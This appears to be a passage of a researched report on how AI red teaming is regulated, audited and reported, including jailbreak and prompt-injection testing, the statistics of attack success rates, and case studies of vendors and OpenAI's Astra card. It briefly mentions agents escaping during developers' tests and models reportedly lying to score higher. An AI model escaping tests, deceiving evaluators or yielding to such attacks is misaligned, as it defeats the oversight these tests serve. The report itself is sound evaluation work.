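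An investigation could be legally difficult because the agents escaped during the companies' own tests and the Act has exemptions for research. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risk. Neither theory would determine whether a developer had hired good enough attackers.

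For now, the European Commission depends heavily on what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check evaluation results itself. The Commission can already evaluate models and appoint independent experts to do so, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments.

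Companies that build products on someone else's model can also prompt an inquiry. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they can complain that the model's developer has broken the rules, including the duty to do adversarial testing. A firm selling a hospital chatbot, for example, might notice weak safeguards long before a regulator did.

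### American laws: audits and attacks

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's SB 53, which took effect a year earlier, it requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Each developer writes its own framework, so one that promises six weeks of attacks by specialists has to carry them out, while one that promises 5,000 scripted prompts from a contractor could keep that promise without having a skilled attacker test the model.

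A duty to audit wouldn't necessarily change this, because an auditor could check the invoices, count the prompts and correctly conclude that the developer had done what it promised. Lawmakers would have to require somebody to try to defeat the safeguards, and preferably specify the skill, access and time that person needs. An audit could then check whether the attempt met those requirements.

Two California bills from 2025 proposed rules for those who check AI companies. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over harm. The certifying body would largely determine how hard a model was attacked, so the testing required might be anything from running a script to weeks of work by experts. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and meet standards of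 conduct. Those standards could make auditors more honest and independent, but they wouldn't require anyone to attack a model.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 leaves the same gap at the federal level. A company that signed it could keep its promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator by hiring one who reads its documents but never prompts its model.

### What the guidance recommends

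Guidance can be more specific than law because it isn't binding. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Britain's online safety regulator, recommends ten practices for companies. These include defining the harm they are testing for, deciding beforehand what result would make a model unsafe, recruiting a varied team, repeating the exercise after major changes, sharing the results and being prepared to cancel a release.

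A contractor following a script could help with several of these. But Ofcom describes red teaming as dynamic, with testers investigating a weakness further once they find it, and testers who have to follow a script can't do that.

Ofcom's worked example is less adversarial than this description. A fictional social media service, used mainly by children, tests a chatbot for content that promotes eating disorders. Its team writes some prompts by hand and uses a language model to turn them into 10,000 variations. Ofcom estimates the exercise would take 143 working days, including 50 for ten technologists to run the attacks. The specialist in eating disorders gets 33 days for planning, analysis and reporting, but none for the attack stage. The plan includes no time for her to follow up if she notices during the analysis that one way of disguising a prompt almost worked.

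In one of Ofcom's real examples, the company set the targets and let testers choose their own methods. Snap, which owns Snapchat, gave hackers about 100 descriptions of images that its AI features should not produce, and paid them for each weakness they found. A member of Snap's safety team was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI but got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

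The law sometimes prevents realistic testing. When Ofcom published its paper, testers in Britain risked prosecution if they got a model to produce child sexual abuse material, even to check its safeguards. The child-safety organisation Thorn suggested testing separately whether a model could produce pornography and whether it could depict children, since a model that could do both could probably combine them.

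NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) is also voluntary. It recommends red teaming for a range of risks and says the quality of the results depends on the team's background and expertise. But it accepts teams of experts, members of the public or both, as well as people working with AI tools. A developer could follow it by using contractors and giving them a script.

In 2024, Ofcom found no agreed industry standard for AI red teaming. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing a specification for it, numbered 42119-7. ISO standards are normally voluntary, but a customer can require one in a contract, and a regulator can refer to it when deciding what counts as good practice.

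OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes a guide to red teaming generative AI and a set of criteria for choosing a red-teaming provider. The guide covers both the model and the software around it. Buyers can make this advice binding by writing it into a contract. For example, a hospital could require attacks designed for its own chatbot and refuse to pay for a replay of jailbreaks from the internet.

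### How the EU regulates attacks on banks

EU financial law is much stricter about who may carry out the attacks. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force for banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires the most important of them to undergo *threat-led penetration testing* at least every three years. A threat intelligence provider studies who might attack the firm and how, and a red team then imitates those attackers against the firm's live systems. Most of the firm's staff, including its defenders, don't know about the test while it is running.

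The table compares these rules with those in the AI Code.

| | Attack on a bank under DORA | Evaluation of an AI model under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' experience | An outside team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each | A relevant PhD or equivalent, a published method or three years' relevant work, as examples |
| Time | At least 12 weeks of active attack | Adequate time, with 20 business days as an example, including preparation and analysis |
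| Outside testers | At least every third test, and every test for the largest banks | Required, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one or the developer can't find anyone qualified |
| Who checks the test | A financial authority follows the test and confirms that it met the rules | The developer reports to the AI Office, which may ask for more |

A bank couldn't meet DORA's testing requirements with scripted prompts or similar methods. Outside testers must supply references from earlier work, carry professional insurance, and either hold a certification or follow a formal code of conduct. After the test, the bank must write a plan to fix the problems they found.

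Much of this could apply to AI. A regulator could set minimum experience for the lead attacker, require a separate threat model before testing starts, and insist on a repair plan. It could also forbid the developer from warning the staff who monitor suspicious accounts. If those staff know the attackers' account names, the test reveals little about whether they would catch a criminal.

The timetable would carry over less well. Three years is far too long between tests for a company that releases several models a year, and 12 weeks of attacks before every release would be a heavy burden. Certification would also be difficult, because most people who jailbreak models lack the kind of established qualifications that penetration testers have. Scale AI's experienced testers struggled with biology, so a general certificate in jailbreaking might not help much.

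Success is also harder to prove with an AI model. A red team can show that it reached a bank's payment system and stop before moving any money. Testers who get a model to give instructions for a biological weapon can't safely follow them to see if they work, so they need experts to judge the instructions. DORA's rules don't provide for such experts.

### When a testing claim is deceptive

Even where no law requires a developer to red-team its model, a false claim to have done so can be illegal. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If it advertises that tests prove something, it must have tests that prove it.

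EU consumer law is more explicit that a business may not mislead consumers about the results of tests on a product or the main features of those tests. The rule protects a parent choosing a chatbot for a child, but a hospital buying one would usually have to rely on its contract or on other laws.

Suppose the company with the burglary chatbot advertises that "former burglars attacked it for six weeks", when a contractor actually sent it 500 prompts from a list. The claim is false, and probably deceptive if customers relied on it. The claim "We red-teamed our chatbot" would be much harder to challenge, because the 500 prompts arguably fit NIST's definition. "Red teaming shows that our chatbot won't help burglars" is riskier, because 500 scripted prompts can't support such a broad conclusion.

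Regulators have acted against AI companies over similar claims. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. It also accused IntelliVision of lacking evidence for its claim that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. The same year, the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over the error rates it advertised for a medical AI product. All three companies settled, so no court decided how much testing would have been enough.

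None of the three cases was about red teaming, and a case about it would probably have no direct precedent. The regulator would have to show what customers understand "red teaming" to mean, and even specialists disagree about that. California's SB 53 provides a more direct basis for enforcement in the most serious cases, because it forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that honestly overestimated a weak test might escape a penalty.

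## How can one tell a substantive test from a marketing claim?

A regulator can act against a developer that invents a test, but the claim "we red-teamed our chatbot" is usually true, and a customer learns very little from it. Anyone deciding whether to rely on it needs details of the test. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for those details in public accounts of six well-known red-teaming exercises and often couldn't find them.

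### The charge of security theatre

The six exercises were Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of Gopher, Anthropic's of two generations of Claude, and the DEF CON competition. Some organisations ran one round of testing, while others used their first results to decide what to test next. The testers were hand-picked experts, crowds, or other language models. Crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, whereas two developers mentioned testing for six or seven months before release.

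Public reporting varied just as much. Only half of the cases included public examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found. Developers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts. Testers found problems in every exercise, but no developer withheld its model as a result. Developers instead proposed or made repairs, and often described them in too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they had worked.

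Security theatre is a visible precaution that reassures people without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI models "verges on security theater". They also warn that red teaming could become "approval-stamping", in which a developer cites the exercise as an assurance without detailing what it found or fixed. Still, in all six cases they examined, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

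No developer withheld its model, but this is weaker evidence of theatre than it may seem, because a developer that has fixed a fault has a good reason to release the model. Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching public reports and news stories, so their study is much better evidence of what companies disclosed than of how well they tested.

### What companies can reasonably keep private

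Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that industry may be using red teaming effectively in private. But a company that keeps its tests private can't expect customers to treat them as evidence.

Some findings, such as working jailbreaks, are unsafe to publish. Anthropic withheld the specifics of its early national security tests for a similar reason. Publishing every transcript could also overwhelm readers.

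These are good reasons to withhold the attacks themselves, but not the basic facts about the test. Feffer and colleagues ask developers to report at least the resources they used, whether the exercise met goals they had set beforehand, what they did about the findings, and what other evaluations the model went through. Knowing the hours and the cost would do little to help an attacker. Feffer and colleagues also want developers to name important risks they knowingly left untested. This is slightly more dangerous because it may show attackers where to start, but a hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know if nobody tested it for medical advice.

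The best reports have improved since 2024. Anthropic has published estimates of its testers' hours, along with the attacks that beat its classifiers. In a document on its GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI reported running an automated search for universal jailbreaks for the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip. It also said it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes the weakness and retests. Tests can now block a model's use, at least inside the company. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff could use it.

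Developers still don't report their tests in a common format, so outsiders compare whatever they can find. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* compares models on 16 points. The first is system card length, which is 153 pages for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 55 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

### Ten things to look for

Feffer and colleagues end with a list of questions to ask before, during and after an exercise, such as what incentives the testers had and who is responsible for fixing the problems found. They call the list a starting point and don't specify which answers are good. The table adapts it for readers who have only the developer's published account, and adds findings from later studies about adaptive attackers and effort. Its examples are for the burglary chatbot.

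The last column applies when a developer claims that its chatbot resists attack. "Fatal" means that without this information a reader has no good reason to believe the claim, even if the test itself was excellent.

| What to look for | A good answer | A vague answer | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | "A gang with a locksmith and a month to spare" | "Bad actors" | Fatal |
| Exact version tested | "Version 2.1 as sold, with its filters on" | "Our latest model" | Fatal |
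| Testers' skill and selection | "Two locksmiths and three people who had broken other chatbots, chosen from 60 applicants" | "Leading experts" | Fatal if the claim is about skilled attackers |
| Freedom to adapt | "Testers chose their own methods and could follow up on near misses" | "A comprehensive set of adversarial prompts" | Fatal, except for claims about old attacks |
| Access | "The public website and a description of the filters" | "Deep access" | Serious, since testers may have had less than a real attacker |
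| Hours spent | "310 hours, at least 40 by each tester" | "Extensive testing" | Fatal if the developer reports no break |
| Scoring rule | "A locksmith judged whether the advice would work" | "The model responded safely" | Fatal to any success rate |
| Failures found | "Four, including one that worked on most questions" | "Valuable insights" | Serious |
| Repairs and retest | "We repaired all four. The same testers tried again for 80 hours and found one more" | "The findings informed our safeguards" | Fatal to a claim that the faults are fixed |
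| Who could publish | "The testers, after we removed working instructions" | "We worked with independent partners" | Weakens the claim |

Other claims need less support. If the developer says only that its testers got burglary advice out of the chatbot, one confirmed example proves it, regardless of who the testers were or how long they took. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempts it from its criticism of attack success rates.

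A test that is strong in one respect can still have a fatal flaw in another. For example, even 300 hours of expert attacks on a version with strict filters are poor evidence about the released version if the developer loosens the filters before launch. It is less serious if the developer's own staff run the test and control the report. The test can still be excellent, and readers can still judge the report, though they have to take more of it on trust.

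Anthropic writes in the summary of its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". To interpret that, a reader needs to know what counts as critical and how hard the testers looked for one. The summary's unfavorable results are easier to use. For example, when Anthropic tested the model as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

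Repairs deserve more attention than they usually get. Feffer and colleagues found that flaws often persisted after researchers reported them to developers. In one of the rare exceptions, researchers told OpenAI how to make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. OpenAI made changes only after the researchers published their paper 90 days later.

The ten checks do not cover whether anyone at the company could have delayed the release. A company might pass all ten and still launch a chatbot with a serious known fault because the sales team had promised a date. Singh and colleagues describe the usual exercise as gathering critical thinkers, giving them access to the system, inviting them to make it misbehave, and using the evidence to reduce the misbehaviour. They argue that red teams should also examine the organisation that built the model, as red teams in other fields often do.

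Any developer that guarantees its model is safe is claiming too much. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) explains why by comparing language models with ordinary software. Each yes-or-no decision in a program can double the number of routes through it, so 20 decisions can produce over a million routes. Nobody can test all the routes in a large program, and estimating its reliability from a sample requires assumptions about where the untested errors are. The same problem arises when a developer tries to predict a model's answers to all future prompts from its answers to a few thousand.

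Spelda and Stritecky conclude that companies' safety claims have become acceptable because of the routines around testing, not because of what the tests can establish. They are right that tests cannot guarantee safety, but a test can still be useful. A buyer may only need to know whether a casual user could break the chatbot in an hour, and a suitable test can give good evidence of that.

### Why success rates from different tests rarely compare

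Suppose two laboratories test the burglary chatbot with the same 100 requests. The first sends each request once and gets burglary advice for one of them, a success rate of 1 per cent. The second sends each request 100 times and counts the request as a success if the chatbot gives the advice at least once. If every attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the second laboratory should expect a rate of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, which makes the same chatbot look far worse.

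The first laboratory's 1 per cent could also have quite different causes, which only repeated attempts would begin to separate.

| What produces the 1 per cent | Expected rate with one attempt per request | Expected rate with 100 attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance of working each time | 1% | 63% |
| One request in 100 always works and the others never do | 1% | 1% |
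| The chatbot never helps, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its harmless answers as harmful | 1% | 63% |

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) covers the mathematics behind all three rows. According to the paper, applying the simple formula to an average over many requests can give the wrong answer, as in the second row. The third row is a particular problem for anyone who uses an automatic judge, because with enough attempts, the judge's small error rate can make a chatbot that never gives burglary advice look easy to break.

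Published research contains similar mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft re-examined a paper that reported an 89 per cent success rate for its new jailbreak and 31 per cent for an older one. The original researchers had given the new method 392 responses per request, from which software picked the most promising, but had judged the older method on one response. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. The comparison therefore couldn't show that the new method was better.

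Chouldechova and colleagues also gave a small Llama 2 model 160 requests without any jailbreak. They sampled 50 answers to each, using a setting that makes answers more random, and got at least one success for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study scored 88 per cent on the same model. Because the two studies used different judges, Chouldechova and colleagues don't treat the figures as directly comparable, but the result suggests that repeated attempts account for much of the apparent success of jailbreaks.

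Even without repetition, a judge's errors can make two equally dangerous chatbots look different. Suppose each chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 50 are really harmful. For the first, the judge correctly marks 38 of the harmful answers and wrongly marks eight of the harmless ones, which gives a success rate of 46 per cent. For the second, it marks 45 of the harmful answers and 15 of the harmless ones, for a rate of 60 per cent. The second chatbot looks much worse, although the judge is right about 80 of the 100 answers in both cases. These counts fit an example that Chouldechova and colleagues give. They also cite a real case in which researchers' judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

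A jailbreak method's reported strength can also depend substantially on which automatic judge the researchers chose. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares human judgements with those of several widely used automatic judges, which define a successful jailbreak differently.

Finally, the requests may not be harmful. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. The study they came from reported success rates above 80 per cent for requests about political activities on two of OpenAI's models. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category, they judged that one was clearly prohibited by OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. This is direct evidence of a poor test, because readers can see the problem in the requests themselves.

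Most of the experiments Chouldechova and colleagues criticise used old models, but the arithmetic applies equally to new ones. The researchers say success rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing, such as one attempt by the same kind of attacker at the same kind of goal, and measure it accurately. They recommend checking the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack method.

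VentureBeat's comparison meets neither condition. It puts Anthropic's report of blocking 96 per cent of prompt injections beside an outside test in which about 20 per cent of injections worked on GPT-5. The article acknowledges that the metrics and attack methods differ, but still suggests the gap shows that Anthropic's products have been hardened. That may be true, but results measured in such different ways can't establish it.

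Comparisons are better when one evaluator runs the same attacks on every model, as Gray Swan does in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the tracker scores models on 17 criteria, 12 of which use tests that Gray Swan introduced with Nvidia. Buyers should be wary when a company helps design tests of its own products, but one of Nvidia's models had the highest prompt-injection rate that Fakti.bg reports.

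### Sama's announcement

In April 2024 Sama, the outsourcing firm whose workers had labelled toxic text for OpenAI, announced a service called Sama Red Team. Engineers and data scientists would ask the client which threats mattered most, test its model for fairness, privacy, public safety and legal compliance, then refine their prompts or write new ones based on the results. SiliconANGLE's *Sama launches Red Team service to enhance AI model safety and reliability* (2024) describes tests that include coaxing passwords out of the model and playing adversaries in scenarios that could lead to mass casualties.

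Sama does reasonably well on two of the checks. It chooses targets with the client, which is a step towards a threat model, and its testers can adapt. It doesn't give testing hours, a scoring rule, failures or a retest, but it was launching a service, not reporting on a finished test, so we can't judge from these omissions whether its red team is good. A client could reasonably ask who judges the answers about mass casualties, because engineers and data scientists may not be able to tell whether a recipe for a poison would work.

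Sama overpromises when it says the team will "identify and fix any issues before they turn into vulnerabilities", because no test can ensure that. Elsewhere in the same announcement, Sama leaves the fixing to the client.

Sama offers to scale up testing with more than 4,000 annotators, whom it describes as full-time staff who have stayed for two to three years on average and have specific training in checking models. That experience is useful in an industry with high turnover. But 4,000 is the number of people Sama could call on in 2024, before its large layoffs, not the number who would attack a given model. If each of them attacked it for 15 minutes, the client could advertise 1,000 hours of testing by 4,000 people, even though none of them had time to learn how the safeguards respond. The annotators would be more useful for checking how widely a known weakness occurs, and Sama mentions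 using large-scale tests to gather more data after its specialists have probed a weakness.

### TaskUs's case study

TaskUs' *Where GenAI Breaks and How Red Teaming Finds it First* describes work for an unnamed global technology company preparing to release text, image, music and video generators. TaskUs assigned 53 annotators to attack 11 kinds of product. The annotators had 15 to 30 minutes of training a day and a weekly knowledge test. Some joined smaller teams focused on particular risks, such as those to children, and the best performers moved into more sensitive work.

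TaskUs's account is more informative than Sama's announcement because it describes a particular project. TaskUs gives the size of the team, explains how testers trained and specialised, and says they went beyond templates. It also says that findings went straight to the client's engineers, who used them to adjust the model. If that is accurate, these contractors had a better connection to the people fixing the model than most of the workers journalists have interviewed.

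The account leaves out information a reader needs to judge the result, including any specific failure the team found and how anyone confirmed that a repair worked. Fifty-three people across 11 products is an average of fewer than five per product, which could be plenty or far too few, depending on how many hours they worked. Software checked the testers' prompts as they wrote them and flagged any that did not meet "safety standards". This may have caught careless mistakes or steered testers towards the kinds of attack the client already expected.

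None of this is evidence that the testing was poor. Confidentiality probably explains some of the gaps, since the client is unlikely to want its supplier to publish its products' faults. A prospective customer could ask TaskUs for an anonymous example of one failure, from the first prompt to the retest. The case study gives good reason to think that TaskUs can organise a serious exercise, but not that the client's products were safe when they launched.

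According to its web page, TaskUs' *Setting AI Safety Benchmarks with Red Teaming* explains how "intensive stress tests" for an "open engineering group" helped inform today's AI safety frameworks. The page names neither the group nor the frameworks, so readers can't check the claim from the page alone.

### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026. The overview's phrase "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" is as vague as anything in Sama's announcement, but the jailbreak section is much more specific. OpenAI attacked the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public product, and it warns that the results measure only one layer of its defences.

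The section describes two kinds of test. In one, OpenAI replays a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and hacking. In the other, attack software talks to Astra and changes strategy in response to its answers. OpenAI reports results for different numbers of attempts, and Astra passes at a given number only if it avoids giving unsafe help every time, so readers can see how well it resists a persistent attacker. OpenAI kept the conversational attackers, and the software that wrote half of the fixed prompts, out of Astra's training, which reduces the risk that Astra had merely learned to recognise them.

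The fixed prompts are a poor basis for comparing Astra with older models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the card, attack software wrote the fixed prompts to beat earlier GPT models. The two percentages probably come from those prompts. If so, part of the gap is due to how OpenAI made the set, because prompts designed to defeat an old model tend to make a new one look better. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that low scores for the earlier models are to be expected. The conversational test is better evidence of improvement.

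OpenAI also reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, which is a large improvement. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once with a probability of about 98 per cent at the old rate and 19 per cent at the new one. With 1,000 tries, the probability at the new rate would be about 88 per cent. Someone who can plant instructions on thousands of web pages could still expect some of them to work.

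The jailbreak section doesn't state how long human attackers spent on Astra or what sort of criminal the tests represent. So it supports the claim that Astra is harder than Sol for OpenAI's attack software to break, but not a claim that a skilled group would need weeks to break it. Gray Swan ran an outside test of prompt injection, and OpenAI gives the AI Security Institute and Apollo their own headings in the card's alignment section. Their names add credibility to that section, but alignment tests measure how the model behaves by itself, not how well it resists a jailbreak.

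OpenAI deserves credit for correcting the card in public. On September 9 it added that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On September 22 it revised Astra's results on a health test because it had set up the test incorrectly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, also shows how quickly a good result can go out of date. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in early tests the two new models resisted attempts to bypass their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI then changed which high-risk requests the models refuse. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for reporting the problem plainly and thought the change had partly fixed it.

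### How the checks can mislead

A developer that knows these checks can write its report to pass them. Testing hours are easy to inflate, because a tester who spends a week rewording the same request still adds 40 hours to the total. The "experts" may be experts in a different field. A reader can partly guard against this by asking the developer to describe one attack in full after fixing the flaw, because the details of how a tester got from a refusal to a harmful answer are hard to fake.

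A report's length is a particularly bad guide to whether a test was substantive. A developer could fill 150 pages with charts of how its model answered fixed prompts, broken down by language and type of harm, without asking anyone to adapt their prompts after a refusal. The report might answer most of the ten questions clearly. Publishing those answers would be better than hiding them, even though they would show that the test was too weak to support a claim about determined attackers.

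The burglary chatbot's developer might publish this note: "In March, 12 contractors sent 600 prewritten prompts in English and Polish to version 2.1, with its filters on. We wanted to know whether January's repairs still worked. Nine prompts got burglary advice. We fixed the filter and sent all 600 again, and one still got through. We did not test attackers who change their approach." A fixed script suited the developer's question about January's repairs, and the developer gave customers an honest answer. The exercise would fail several of the checks as a test of resistance to skilled attackers, because the contractors followed a script, had no special skill and may have finished in two days, but the developer doesn't claim to have tested that.

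The checks also favour large companies, which can pay people to write long reports. Candid companies can look weak under these checks, because a customer who sees nine failures in that note and none in a competitor's brochure may choose the competitor. The customer should first ask the competitor how many failures its own testers found.
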